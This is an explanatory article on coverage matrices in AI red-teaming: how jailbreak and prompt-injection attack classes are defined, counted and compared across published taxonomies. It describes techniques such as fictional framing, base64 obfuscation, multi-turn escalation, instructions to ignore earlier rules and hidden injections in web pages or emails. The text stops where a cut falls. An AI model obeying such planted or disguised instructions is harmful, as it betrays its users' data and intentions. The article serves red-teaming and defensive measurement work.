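# Coverage matrices in AI red-teaming: how attack classes are defined and kept stable across model generations

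## What a coverage matrix records

In AI red-teaming, a coverage matrix is a table that records which kinds of attack testers have tried against a system, for which harms, and with what result. In the simplest layout, each row is a kind of harm, each column is a kind of attack, and each cell holds the test results for that pair. The term has no standard definition. Researchers and companies use it, or similar terms, for tables with quite different rows and columns, so readers have to find out what a particular matrix records before drawing conclusions from it.

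Red-teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's agreement, to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. The practice is older than its use on AI. In computer security, *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) describes red-teamers as pursuing an objective while avoiding detection, to show what a successful breach would do. Microsoft set up a red team for AI systems in 2018, and *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's work as emulating real attacks against whole products, meaning the model together with its filters, tools and databases.

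They also distinguish red-teaming from benchmarking. A benchmark runs the same dataset on several models, which makes the models easy to compare, but it measures harms that somebody has already defined. Red-teaming takes far more human effort and can find harms that nobody had thought to define. A coverage matrix gives red-teaming some of a benchmark's structure, but it has no row for a harm that nobody has named yet.

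### Harm, attack class, variant and generation method

A tester might try to get an email assistant to help with a scam. The harm sought is help with fraud, which belongs to a hazard category. The tester might put the request inside a piece of fiction, so that the model treats the harmful text as a character's lines. Fictional framing is the attack class, a group of attacks that share a mechanism, whatever their wording. The particular story, with its characters and phrasing, is a variant. The generation method is how the tester got the story. They might have written it by hand, copied it from a forum, or had another language model rewrite a draft until one version worked.

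Any one of these can change without changing the others. For example, the same fictional framing can be used for a request about self-harm. A courtroom drama can replace a detective story without changing the mechanism, and a person and a program can write the same sentence.

Some published classifications do not separate attack techniques from hazards. *Guarding the Guardrails* criticises earlier work on jailbreaks (inputs meant to make a model produce output that its safety training should refuse) for emphasising categories of risk over techniques. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026), written for the benchmarking consortium MLCommons, sorts attacks by how a prompt manipulates the model and leaves out the hazard. It does so partly because a developer who knows only that a model helped with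 fraud does not know which manipulation worked. The paper also calls for several variants of each mechanism, which should differ in structure but not so much that the category changes its meaning.

Generation methods cause a different confusion, because researchers tend to name an attack after the algorithm that found it. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), for example, uses a model's internal gradients to search for a string of characters that, when added to a harmful request, makes the model comply. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) lists GCG among 77 generation methods, which it keeps separate from 430 types of attack. The string that GCG produces has its own entry, and the paper's matrix classes it as obfuscation because it works by getting past input filters. Separating the string from the method seems right, since the model receives the same input whether the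 sender computed the string or copied it from a website.

The border between a variant and an attack class is harder to define. *AI security testing*, a guide from the AI Exchange of the software-security community OWASP, tells testers to collect a base set of attacks and then apply "variation algorithms" to it, such as swapping in synonyms, changing the formatting or encoding the text. The guide thus treats encoding as a way to produce variants, while Maple and colleagues treat encoding-based obfuscation as a separate mechanism. Either choice can work, but it changes the table. A team that treats encoding as variation will spread its encoded prompts over every column, and will have no single column to check when a new model turns out to read ciphers well.

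### An invented matrix

Suppose a company uses four attack classes to test its email assistant for three hazards. Fictional framing puts the harmful request in a story or a role. Encoded text disguises it in a cipher or an unusual script. Gradual escalation starts with harmless questions and moves towards the harmful request over several turns. Indirect prompt injection places the attacker's instructions in material the model reads, here an incoming email, rather than in the user's message.

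| Hazard category | Fictional framing | Encoded text | Gradual escalation | Indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with fraud | 14 of 200 (March 2026) | 0 of 200 (March 2026) | 9 of 60 (April 2026) | 6 of 50 (June 2026) |
| Encouragement of self-harm | 0 of 200 (March 2026) | Untested | 3 of 60 (April 2026) | Untested |
| Disclosure of private data | 0 of 10 (September 2025) | Untested | 0 of 60 (April 2026) | 11 of 50 (June 2026) |

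Each entry records the number of successes, the number of attempts and the month of the test. An attempt is one complete conversation, and a judge, either a person or another model, decides whether it succeeded. The attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. It is 7% for fictional framing aimed at fraud and 22% for indirect prompt injection aimed at private data.

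Three cells are untested, four have attempts but no successes, and five have successes. If the company printed only success rates and left zero or missing rates blank, seven of the twelve cells would be blank. An executive glancing at the page would probably see all seven as good results.

*Analytics & Reporting*, documentation from the red-teaming software company Dreadnode, describes a heatmap that uses grey for "no data", so untested cells stay visible. But its colour key starts at 1%, with green for 1% to 29%, so it has no colour for a cell in which every attempt failed. The OWASP AI Exchange guide tells testers to report untested threat categories explicitly and to treat a gap in coverage as a finding. It also tells them to report rates instead of a single pass or fail, because a language model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time.

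The number of attempts also matters when the success rate is zero. Ten failed attempts against private data are much weaker evidence than two hundred failed attempts against fraud, but a matrix that shows only success rates has "0%" in both cells. If an attack works one time in twenty and each attempt is independent, ten attempts will all fail about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), while two hundred will almost never all fail.

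The matrix records the date because a result applies to the version of the system that the testers attacked. The September 2025 entry may describe a model that the company has since replaced. A version number would identify that version better than a month does, and a careful team would store both.

Real matrices may also need a "not applicable" label. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that small models often cannot read base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, so testing a small model with advanced encodings probably wastes effort. "Not applicable" describes that cell better than "untested". The label should lapse when a larger model replaces the small one, since the larger model may understand the encoding and follow the instructions inside it.

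### The record behind each cell

A cell such as "6 of 50" is a count of individual findings, and each finding has many more than two properties. Microsoft's red team describes its findings with a fixed set of fields, which Bullwinkel and colleagues call an ontology. *System* is the model or application under test, and *Actor* is the person the testers imitate. A *tactic* is a high-level stage of an attack, such as reconnaissance; a *technique* is a method, such as a jailbreak; and a *procedure* is the list of steps needed to reproduce the attack. *Weakness* is the vulnerability that made the attack possible, and *Impact* is the downstream harm.

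A table of hazards by attack classes records roughly two of these fields, with Impact as the rows and Technique as the columns. Variants of an attack class correspond to Procedure. The team records System, Actor, Tactic and Weakness only if it makes a separate table for each.

One of Microsoft's own examples shows why the missing fields matter. A scammer sends an email containing a hidden instruction, and an assistant that summarises the victim's mail follows it and displays a malicious link. The finding belongs in the column for indirect prompt injection, but its row depends on what the link does. The link might steal data or install malware, and until someone records which, the finding could go in more than one row.

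Bullwinkel and colleagues fill in the fields for five cases from their operations:

| System | Actor | What the testers did | Weakness | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that reads images and text | Hostile user | Placed harmful instructions inside an image | Insufficient safety training | Illegal content |
| Advanced language model | Scammer | Jailbroke the model and connected it to speech software | Insufficient safety training | A person falls for a scam |
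| Chatbot | User in distress | Held conversations as someone in distress | Improper safety training | Harm to the user's mental health |
| Image generator | Average user | Asked for pictures of people without stating their gender | Model bias | Stereotyped images |
| Video-processing application | Hostile user | Uploaded a crafted video file | Outdated software component | Access to privileges the user should not have |

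The actors in the third and fourth rows are not attackers. Microsoft's ontology does not require the user to be hostile, and Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it by accident than when an attacker elicits the same content. A matrix whose columns are all attack classes has no place for these findings. The simplest fix is to add a column for plain requests that contain no attack. This column would also serve as a baseline. Maple and colleagues measure how a system responds to unmodified prompts before they apply any attack, so that they can see what the attack added.

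In the video case, the testers exploited a known flaw in an outdated component, server-side request forgery, which lets an outsider make a server send requests on the outsider's behalf. They did not manipulate the model. A matrix that holds only attacks on language models would omit this attack, and every cell could show a good result while the product's video software remained vulnerable.

Many findings also belong in more than one cell. In another Microsoft operation, testers used prompts in a less common language to discover the names of internal functions, then used indirect prompt injection to produce a script that called those functions, and then ran the script to extract private user data. A single column describes only part of a compound attack like this, which needs two or more mechanisms at once. In *CART*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) give every test one primary row and one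 primary column, and allow secondary tags when it spans several behaviours. They also keep each test's prompt, response, judgement, score and origin, so that someone can later count the tests differently.

The order in which a team fills in the fields also matters. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with Impact, by deciding what harm could follow from the product where people use it, and then working backwards to the routes an attacker might take. For a matrix, this means choosing the rows before the columns. A model used for creative writing and the same model used to summarise patients' records may need the same attack classes but very different hazards.

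### ATT&CK, ATLAS and test coverage in software

The attack grid came to AI largely through MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government. Strom and colleagues trace the grid to FMX, a research environment that MITRE set up in 2010 within its own corporate network. One team there imitated known attackers while another tried to detect them, and both needed shared names for what the attackers did. MITRE wrote the first version of ATT&CK in September 2013 and published it in May 2015, with 96 techniques under 9 tactics.

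In ATT&CK, tactics are an attacker's short-term goals, and techniques are the means of reaching them. Each tactic heads a column that lists its techniques. F5 (2021), a security vendor, warns that the word "matrix" can mislead because no rows run across the columns. Two techniques that appear side by side are not related by their position.

MITRE applied this design to AI in *ATLAS* (2020). MITRE (2023) describes it as a knowledge base modelled on ATT&CK and names internal red-teaming among its uses. By August 2026 it had grown to 16 tactics, 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques, according to *What is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide by the security company Expel. Each ATLAS technique has a description, a list of the kinds of system it applies to and a maturity label of "Feasible", "Demonstrated" or "Realized". The label describes the technique in general, so "Realized" does not mean that the technique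 works on any particular company's chatbot.

ATLAS is therefore a catalogue until someone adds test results. A company that has tried prompt injection against its product five thousand times and a company that has never tried it will find the same entry in ATLAS. To get a coverage matrix from it, a company would have to pick the techniques that apply to its system, cross them with hazards or targets, run the tests, and record the attempts, successes and dates. Microsoft's team uses ATLAS as a source of names, mapping its techniques to ATT&CK or ATLAS "whenever possible", but in the case of the distressed user, the technique "LLM Roleplaying" has no catalogue number beside it.

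Strom and colleagues say that covering every ATT&CK technique is unrealistic and that ATT&CK is not a checklist. They give the example of a defender who records every use of the Windows command `ipconfig` and believes this covers the technique of learning how a computer's network is set up. An attacker can get the same details through PowerShell, another tool on the same machine. Similarly, a model that refuses one fictional framing has refused only one of many variants in that attack class.

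In software testing, coverage usually means the share of a program's statements or branches that a set of tests executes. Full statement coverage shows that every line ran at least once, but the program can easily still have bugs, just as a model can still be vulnerable to an attack class after every attempt recorded in a cell has failed. A program's lines can be counted, but nobody has a complete list of the attacks that could work on a language model, so "80% of cells filled" means 80% of the cells the testers chose to include.

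### Other rows and columns

Published matrices use quite different axes. Iyer and colleagues cross an attacker's targets with techniques. Zhang and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, cross risks with the capabilities that a test exercises, and call the result a coverage matrix. Dreadnode's heatmap crosses prompt transformations with attack algorithms. The table below compares them with the invented matrix and ATLAS.

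| Layout | Rows | Columns | Contents of a cell | Attack classes as columns? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | Hazard categories | Attack classes | Successes, attempts, date | Yes |
| Target by technique | Four attacker targets | Six techniques, sorted by the defence they get around | Number of known attack types; in a second version, the benchmarks that test them | Yes |
| Risk by capability | Twelve risk categories | Nine capabilities, such as reasoning or tool governance | Tests assigned to that pair and the failures among them | No |
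| Transformation by algorithm | Ways of altering a prompt, including none | Algorithms or strategies that run the attack | Attack success rate | No, the rows come closer |
| ATLAS | None | Tactics | Techniques, with no test results | No |

Only the target-by-technique matrix has attack classes as its columns in the sense used for the invented example. Its cells count what researchers have published, not the results of attacks on a system. An empty cell means either that Iyer and colleagues found no such attack in the literature or that the attack would have to get past two defences at once. Neither is the same as "untested" in a company's own matrix.

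The risk-by-capability matrix keeps attack strategies in a third list outside the table. Zhang and colleagues chose this layout so that the columns show whether a model that fails on prompt injection does so because it follows the wrong instruction, misuses a tool or becomes less careful in another language. But the rows mix ways of attacking, such as prompt injection and jailbreak susceptibility, with hallucination, which can happen without an attacker. To find out which attack strategies the testers used on a given risk, a reader has to go back to the individual records.

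Dreadnode's columns are mixed in a similar way. Tree of Attacks with Pruning is a generation method, a search in which one model keeps proposing and discarding prompts. Crescendo, which has its own column, escalates gradually over several turns and could equally be an attack class. The rows, which include role-play wrappers and base64, are closer to mechanisms. Neither axis lists hazards, so a red cell at 95% combines results for whatever harms the testers were pursuing.

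A team with full records can draw several of these tables from one set of tests, and the choice of table can change what the results seem to show. *Jailbreak Foundry* (ICML 2026) groups a single matrix of success rates in two ways. The first grouping is by how the attacker searched for a prompt. Against GPT-4, attacks that learned from the target model's replies succeeded 71.5% of the time, and attacks that sampled independent variants succeeded 45.0% of the time. Against the newer GPT-5.1, the order reversed, with 26.8% for learning from replies and 50.9% for sampling. The second grouping is by the form of the prompt. Against GPT-5.1, prompts with a "formal" carrier succeeded 65.2% of the time and obfuscated prompts 26.0%. The grouping by form is more useful to a developer deciding what to train the model against, because an attacker can switch search methods without changing the kind of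 prompt that reaches the model.

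## Ways of dividing attacks into classes

Each column of a coverage matrix holds one class of attack, and researchers define these classes in many different ways. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of prompt injection, use that term for any text that overrides the instructions of an application or its user, whether it arrives in the user's message or in a document. They collected 1,488 categories from 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes. Some schemes sort attacks by their effect, some by their route into the model, and some by how the attacker produced them. None of the more than twenty public datasets they surveyed uses a standard set of attack categories.

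Two attacks on the email assistant show how much the choice of classes matters. In one, a user asks for a scam letter but encodes the request in base64 so that a filter for English words misses it. In the other, an innocent user asks the assistant to summarise a web page that contains an instruction to send the user's recent emails to an outside address.

### Five principles for drawing columns

Sorting by harm puts the scam letter under fraud and the web-page attack under disclosure of private data. A developer who sees failures under fraud could train the model on more fraud requests, or add a filter that checks its output for scam letters. The filter can work however the request arrived, but the extra training may achieve nothing if the model already refuses such requests in English and fails only when they arrive in base64. In long conversations, an attacker can spread the harmful purpose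 over several innocent-looking messages. *Guarding the Guardrails* finds that the purpose often becomes explicit only late in the conversation, so harm labels give little help in spotting the early steps.

Harm columns do last, because harms such as fraud remain unacceptable however much models improve. A company drops a column only when it changes its policy or its product can no longer cause that harm. Harms would therefore work well as rows instead. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses them this way. It applies attacks to a set of 24 harmful requests for each of eleven hazards, so the harm stays fixed while the attack varies.

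Sorting by manipulation mechanism groups attacks by how the text gets the model to comply. The base64 request is obfuscation. The web-page attack could go in several columns, depending on whether the page gives a plain order, imitates a system message or invents an emergency. When the model fails in one of these columns, the developer learns which weakness to train against. If role-play works, for example, the model's refusals probably depend too much on the role it is playing, and the developer could train it on the same requests inside and outside a role. The role-play column would become obsolete if refusals stopped depending on the role. Columns could also merge, as Damianakis and Psounis would do with two of their classes if models turned out to process them in a single decision. They admit, though, that their account of a model's "decisions" is a simplified description of its behaviour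 and not of its architecture.

A column can instead stand for the defence that the attack gets past. The base64 request gets past input filtering, and the web page gets past the boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted data. A failure then shows which defence to repair, and often which team has to repair it. But many attacks get past more than one defence. The base64 request has to get past the input filter, the model's safety training and any output filter, so somebody has to decide which of these to record it under. Defence columns become obsolete when the design of the defences changes. If a developer replaced separate text and image filters with one classifier that handled both equally well, failures in the two columns would lead to the same repair.

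Delivery channel is the route by which the attacker's text reaches the model, such as the user's message, a web page, an email or a tool's output. A failure in the web-page column suggests changes to the product, such as removing the assistant's permission to send mail after it reads an untrusted page, or making it ask the user first. That column disappears when the product loses web access, and new ones appear whenever the product gains a feature. Damianakis and Psounis point out that recent attacks through tool descriptions, stored memories and messages between agents are mostly new channels for familiar manipulations. A table sorted by channel can therefore keep growing even when attackers find no new way to fool a model.

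The channel still matters because it determines how much authority a piece of text should have. Damianakis and Psounis used several AI companies' documents to rank the developer's instructions as having high authority, the user's message medium, and web pages and tool outputs none. "Forward my last ten emails" is a reasonable instruction from the user but an attack when it comes from a web page.

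Classifying attacks by generation method, the fifth principle, reveals the least about the model. If one person wrote both example attacks by hand, they belong in the same column. A failure mainly shows how much effort an attacker needs. *Jailbreak Foundry* sorts methods along a scale from writing a single prompt with no search to repeatedly adjusting the prompt in response to the target's replies. A developer could make repeated adjustment harder by limiting retries or watching for streams of near-identical prompts, but neither measure would stop a prompt that works the first time. These columns also become outdated quickly, as better search algorithms replace old ones. Iyer and colleagues found Greedy Coordinate Gradient under 29 names in 376 papers, so a table with a column for every named algorithm could easily include the same attack several times.

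*Jailbreak Foundry* records the search method as a label beside the form of the prompt. Generation method works well as a stored field like this, and harm works well as a row. That leaves mechanism, defence and channel as the serious candidates for columns. Published taxonomies differ mainly in how they combine these three.

### The MLCommons taxonomy

MLCommons published its taxonomy, Jailbreak 0.7, in February 2026 as groundwork rather than a benchmark release. Version 0.5 had measured how far a model's safety declined under attack, but it grouped the attacks under loose descriptive labels. Maple and colleagues report that users of version 0.5 could not tell which kinds of manipulation a model resisted, or whether a manipulation that worked for one hazard would work for others. Improved scores could have come from a more robust model or just a different mix of attacks.

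They therefore set six requirements for the new taxonomy, a tree whose leaves are the lowest-level categories.

| Requirement | What it demands | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only scope | Attacks manipulate a single prompt to a model already in use | Jailbreaks mix with poisoned training data and tool exploits, so nobody knows whether the prompt or the system caused a failure |
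| Mechanism first | The top level sorts attacks by how they get past safeguards | Encoding and rewording share a label such as "policy evasion" |
| One prompt, one leaf | Each prompt has exactly one lowest-level category | Double counting inflates coverage |
| One splitting rule | Each category divides by a single criterion | One level sorts by intent and the next by format, so a new attack fits several places |
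| Executable categories | Every category has concrete prompts that testers can run | Testers cannot turn an abstract category into a test |
| Coverage of major families | The tree spans the main ways of getting past safeguards | The benchmark tests mostly role-play |

Maple and colleagues compared eight earlier frameworks with this list and found that none met more than three of the six requirements, while their own met all of them. This is weaker evidence than it looks because they wrote the list for the benchmark they were building. A taxonomy of multi-turn attacks would fail the first requirement by design but might still be the right one for a company with a chatbot.

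The mechanism-first rule divides the tree only by how the attacker manipulates a single prompt, not by the attacker's intent, the harm or the part of the system under attack. Maple and colleagues drafted the tree from earlier taxonomies, then tried to place attacks from papers and practitioners' lists published between 2015 and 2025. When an attack fitted two places or none, they sharpened the definitions or changed the tree.

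The tree has four main branches. *Perturbation* changes the surface form of a request but keeps its meaning, for instance through misspellings, synonyms or the passive voice. *Encoding abuse* changes how the text represents the request, through ciphers, invisible characters or rigid formats such as data files. *Overt carriers* use open, readable language, such as an order to ignore earlier rules or an invitation to play an unrestricted character. *Composition and ordering* relies on the arrangement of the prompt. An attacker might surround a harmful request with harmless ones, or split it into fragments for the model to reassemble.

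The perturbation branch does not follow the mechanism-first rule consistently. It divides into plain perturbations, which an attacker edits by hand for one prompt, and transfer perturbations, which come from automated rewriting or repeated probing and should work on many prompts. This partly divides attacks by how they are generated. If a person and a program made the same synonym substitution, the two identical prompts would fall into different classes. Maple and colleagues also say that a prompt's class should depend only on its observable properties, but here it seems to depend on how the prompt was produced.

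Maple and colleagues exclude multi-turn attacks because the result depends on the state of the conversation and on an attacker who adapts, both of which make labelling and controlled testing harder. They exclude indirect prompt injection because it involves several system components and the origin of the text can be unclear. They also leave out training-time attacks, flaws in the surrounding infrastructure, campaigns that mainly deceive people, and prompts that combine techniques with no dominant one. Finally, they exclude attacks across languages, although the sixth requirement lists translation among the families a taxonomy should cover.

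These limits make sense for a benchmark that has to give different laboratories the same result. But in the invented matrix for the company with the email assistant, the limits would remove two of the four columns, gradual escalation and indirect prompt injection. Indirect prompt injection had the highest success rate of any attack class in that matrix.

### Six columns defined by their defences

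Iyer and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks built their matrix in May 2026 from 932 papers on attacks against language models. They took its rows from STRIDE, a list of threats that software engineers use to anticipate what could go wrong with a system. The letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

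Four of the six STRIDE categories became targets. Tampering became *safety and alignment bypass*, in which the attacker wants harmful output. Elevation of privilege became *system and tool hijacking*, in which the attacker wants the model to take an action. Information disclosure became *information exfiltration*, and denial of service became *service disruption*. Getting a model to write malware is a safety bypass, while getting it to run malware is a hijacking. These belong in separate rows because a content filter may stop the first, but the second calls for access controls.

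Iyer and colleagues dropped spoofing and repudiation as irrelevant to attacks on a model in use. Many such attacks do use spoofing, by imitating a system message or an administrator. But spoofing is a way of reaching a target and rarely the target itself, so it makes sense as part of a column, not as a row.

Each of the six columns stands for a layer of defence. Iyer and colleagues define each column by the ideal defence that would make the attacks in it fail. The last column of the table shows how many of the 507 leaves belong to each of the six.

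| Technique | Layer that the attack gets past | Defence that would neutralise it | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional | Priority among instructions | A model that always keeps to the correct order of priority | 110 |
| Persuasion and deception | Safety training | Training that withstands social manipulation | 122 |
| Obfuscation | Input filtering | A model that perfectly decodes every representation | 132 |
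| Cross-modal | Safety measures designed only for text | Equal protection for text, images, audio and video | 61 |
| Indirect injection | Boundaries between trusted and untrusted sources | A model that perfectly separates the privileges of system, user and outside data | 49 |
| Model internals | The model's architecture and internal representations | Changes to the architecture, such as resistance to side channels | 33 |

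Side channels are indirect signals, such as response times, that an attacker can use to learn something about the model. The model-internals column also includes attacks that change a model's internal activity while it runs, and some of these attacks require access to its weights. A company that only rents a model through an interface cannot test most of these attacks or fix the weaknesses behind them.

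The definitions give a developer a clear goal for each column, but the goals overlap. A model that always followed the correct priority among instructions would rank a web page below its user, so it would also resist indirect injection. Damianakis and Psounis rank user messages and web pages on one scale of authority, which also suggests a single defence. The instructional and indirect-injection columns differ mainly in the channel through which attacks arrive. The same is largely true of the cross-modal column, which covers attacks that arrive as images, audio or video. The scheme is less purely about defences than its definitions suggest, and Iyer and colleagues say that the principle emerged from clusters of mechanisms already in their taxonomy. They took the column for 333 of the 507 leaves directly from that taxonomy and assigned the other 174 individually.

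Another problem with the definition of obfuscation is that perfect decoding helps only if the model's safety training also applies to the decoded text. A model that learns to read base64 may then write the scam letter, so better decoding could at first raise the attack success rate in this column. A more accurate definition might refer to a model that responds to a request the same way however the user writes it.

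### Seven families, and a later scheme with six

*Guarding the Guardrails*, from Sapienza University of Rome, sorts attacks by how their language works on the model. In its red-teaming challenge, 48 students attacked Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English, in two-hour sessions. The team annotated the resulting 1,364 conversations, which average about three adversarial prompts each. They based their taxonomy on earlier literature and refined it using the students' attacks.

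The taxonomy has seven families:

- Impersonation and fictional scenarios give the model a role or place the request in a story, a game or a supposed research project.
- Privilege escalation claims special authority, for example by telling the model that it is in administrator mode or that someone has already jailbroken it. Writing in capitals also counts.
- Persuasion uses social pressure, including false evidence, appeals to experts, flattery, urgency and threats.
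- Cognitive overload distracts the model with extra tasks, mathematical puzzles, fragments to reassemble or very long prompts.
- Encoding and obfuscation disguise the text with misspellings, split words, paraphrases or unusual scripts and languages.
- Goal conflict sets the model's objectives against each other.
- Data poisoning usually means corrupting the data a model learns from, but here it is a family of jailbreaks that work through the prompt.

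Iyer and colleagues have many more lowest-level categories than *Guarding the Guardrails*, but they group role-play, hypothetical stories, social engineering and persuasion under one heading, deceptive and psychological manipulation, which contains 79 of those categories. *Guarding the Guardrails* puts fictional roles and persuasion in separate families. A developer preparing training examples needs that distinction, because a model may ignore flattery but still comply when given a fictional role. However, none of its seven families identifies a web page, an email or a tool as the route of attack, so Iyer and colleagues' scheme is more useful to a developer deciding which part of the product to isolate.

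Even schemes meant to sort attacks by mechanism can put the same attack in different classes. Suppose an attacker splits a harmful request into pieces and asks the model to join them. Maple and colleagues put this under composition and ordering, because the attack works through the arrangement of the prompt. *Guarding the Guardrails* puts it under cognitive overload, because joining the pieces diverts the model's attention. Damianakis and Psounis put it under obfuscation, because the pieces make the request harder to recognise. All three explanations are plausible, and the text of the prompt doesn't show which is correct.

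Damianakis and Psounis try to reduce this uncertainty by classifying attacks according to which part of the text the attacker changes while keeping the request the same. They find six such parts, each with its own class and type of defence. *Instruction manipulation* changes the instructions themselves, for example by cancelling earlier ones, and calls for training on which instructions take priority. *Structural spoofing* changes where the text appears to come from, and a developer can counter it by marking untrusted text clearly. *Obfuscation* makes the text harder to inspect, which calls for decoding before filtering. *Social engineering* supplies a reason to comply, and one defence is to verify claims of authority outside the conversation. *Scenario framing* changes the role or world in which the model judges the request, so the developer has to train refusals that hold in any scenario.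 *Output coercion* dictates the form of the answer, perhaps by forbidding a refusal, and output filters can catch the result.

Damianakis and Psounis accept a new class only if it calls for a different type of defence from the existing ones, which is partly why their classes come with defences. This brings the mechanism principle close to the defence principle without making every column depend on how a company's filters are currently designed. They call their six classes a useful approximation and accept that other counts are possible. For instance, merging social engineering with scenario framing would still make sense, but a developer could no longer tell whether an attack worked by giving the model a reason or a role.

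### Placing the two attacks

The base64 request causes little trouble in any of these schemes. The web page is much harder to place.

| Scheme | Scam letter requested in base64 | Instruction in a web page to send emails |
|---|---|---|
| Maple and colleagues (Jailbreak 0.7) | Encoding abuse | Excluded |
| Iyer and colleagues | Obfuscation | Indirect injection |
| *Guarding the Guardrails* | Encoding and obfuscation | No family for the channel, so the wording decides |
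| Damianakis and Psounis | Obfuscation | Any of the six classes, depending on the wording, with the channel recorded separately |

The agreement in the middle column is partly superficial, because the categories have different boundaries. If the scam request were paraphrased rather than encoded, *Guarding the Guardrails* and Damianakis and Psounis would still class it as obfuscation, but Maple and colleagues would class it as perturbation. Two teams that both report a 10% success rate for obfuscation may therefore have tested different prompts. The papers also differ in scope. Damianakis and Psounis count the base64 request only if it overrides instructions the assistant already has. If the user sent the same text to a model with no such instructions, they would treat it as a jailbreak and leave it out.

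Attacks that rely on encoding alone also seem to be rare. Damianakis and Psounis found 252 obfuscated attacks in public benchmarks, and only four used no other class of manipulation. Most also contained instruction manipulation, such as an order to ignore previous instructions, so a failure in an obfuscation column may not be due to the encoding.

The web page's author can hide the instruction in a comment that browsers do not display, so that a human reader misses it but the model receives it as ordinary text, or write it in invisible characters that reach the model. Damianakis and Psounis treat the first case as a matter of delivery, and they label the second obfuscation as well. The first calls for better handling of web pages, and the second also calls for a filter that can read invisible characters.

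The web page fits easily into a column of Iyer and colleagues' table, but its row is less clear. Sending emails is an action, which suggests hijacking, but the attacker wants private data, which suggests exfiltration. Iyer and colleagues count no attack types under exfiltration by indirect injection, yet they list two public benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, as testing it. Such attacks clearly exist, so the empty cell seems to result from how they classified the literature. If the page instead contained a request for a scam letter, the attack would fall in another empty cell, because it would have to get past both the trust boundary and the model's safety training.

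Omitting web pages as a source of attacks is hard to defend for a product that reads the web. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injected instructions. Sorting attacks only by wording is also inadequate, because a model may refuse a plain instruction from its user but follow the same instruction from a tool.

The invented matrix has this problem too. Fictional framing and encoded text are mechanisms, but indirect prompt injection is a channel, so an encoded instruction in an incoming email belongs in two columns. The simplest fix is probably to use mechanisms as columns and record the channel for every test. The company could then make one table for user messages and another for outside content, and compare how the same manipulation works in each. Filling both tables would take roughly twice as many tests.

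### How many columns to have

A matrix with too few columns can hide important changes. Suppose one obfuscation column contains 100 attempts in base64 and 100 with misspellings. Against the old model, 2 of the base64 attempts and 18 of the misspelled ones succeed. Against the new model, those numbers are reversed. The column's success rate is 10% both times, even though the new model is more vulnerable to base64 and less vulnerable to misspellings.

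Averages can conceal differences between attack classes, as in the October benchmark from MLCommons. Maple and colleagues found that attacks raised the share of unsafe answers across eight models from 11.08% to 18.65%. A matrix with a single column for all jailbreaks would show only that rise of about 7.6 percentage points. When they separated the attack categories, the highest average success rates were for role-play and templates, along with wrappers and schemas, which put a request inside a structured format. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests, possibly because they detected the form of a jailbreak and refused it regardless of its content.

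Even a very long list can be too coarse in places. Iyer and colleagues list 507 leaf classes, 60 of which each contain ten or more distinct techniques. The leaf for altered images contains 126 attacks. The researchers recommend dividing it by what the attacker does to the image: gradient-based changes, images made with diffusion models, adversarial patches, and tricks with printed text.

However, adding columns quickly increases the number of attempts needed. Suppose the company can make 800 attempts for each hazard and divides them evenly among the columns. The table below shows how many attempts each cell would get at different levels of detail. It also shows the chance that every attempt in a cell fails if the attack works one time in twenty, as in the earlier calculation.

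| Columns | Attempts per cell | Chance of seeing no success |
|---|---|---|
| 4, as in the invented matrix | 200 | Below 0.01% |
| 17, the leaves of the MLCommons taxonomy | 47 | 9% |
| 34, the techniques of Damianakis and Psounis | 23 | 31% |
| 131, their sub-techniques | 6 | 74% |
| 430, the attack types of Iyer and colleagues | Fewer than 2 | At least 90% |

With 131 columns, about three-quarters of the cells for attacks this weak would show no successes, and the company might conclude that its assistant was safe against them. Cells with some successes would be unreliable too. If 5 of 24 attempts succeed, the observed rate is 21%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 40%, so a new model could halve the true rate without the company detecting it.

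MLCommons ran into this limit with its October benchmark. Its taxonomy has four families, eight categories and seventeen leaves, and the benchmark tests at least one leaf in every category but not all seventeen. Maple and colleagues published results by attack category and by hazard only as averages across the eight models. They withheld the more detailed results for individual models because they could not give reliable margins of error. The sample was small, with 24 requests per hazard, and reusing those requests with several attacks did not make it larger. The automated judge also made more errors than they had aimed for, which more attempts alone would not fix.

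The two MLCommons papers have different purposes and therefore need different amounts of detail. In the February paper, Maple and colleagues wanted a tree that was neither very deep nor a flat list of dozens of leaves, and they required at least one real attack for each leaf. One attack is enough to show that a category exists, but measuring how well a model resists that category takes many more.

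A team can keep both levels by storing a detailed label with every attempt and adding the attempts together for the main table. A separate column is worthwhile when its attacks need a different fix and the team can run enough attempts to measure them. With 800 attempts per hazard, the company could run six columns at about 133 attempts each and label base64 and misspellings separately within obfuscation. If base64 attempts began to succeed more often after a model update, the company could give them their own column and more of the next round's attempts.

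## Deciding which class an attack belongs to

A column is usable only if different testers put the same attacks in it. Suppose two testers at the email company log the same prompt, a detective story containing a base64-encoded request for a scam letter. One files it under fictional framing and the other under encoded text. If the first tester labels the spring results and the second labels the autumn results, the success rate for encoded text may rise even though the assistant has not changed.

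Maple and colleagues require independent labellers to reach the same answer for the same prompt. Otherwise, they argue, differences between labellers distort the success rates for each class, and comparisons between systems or benchmark releases become largely meaningless.

### One prompt, one leaf

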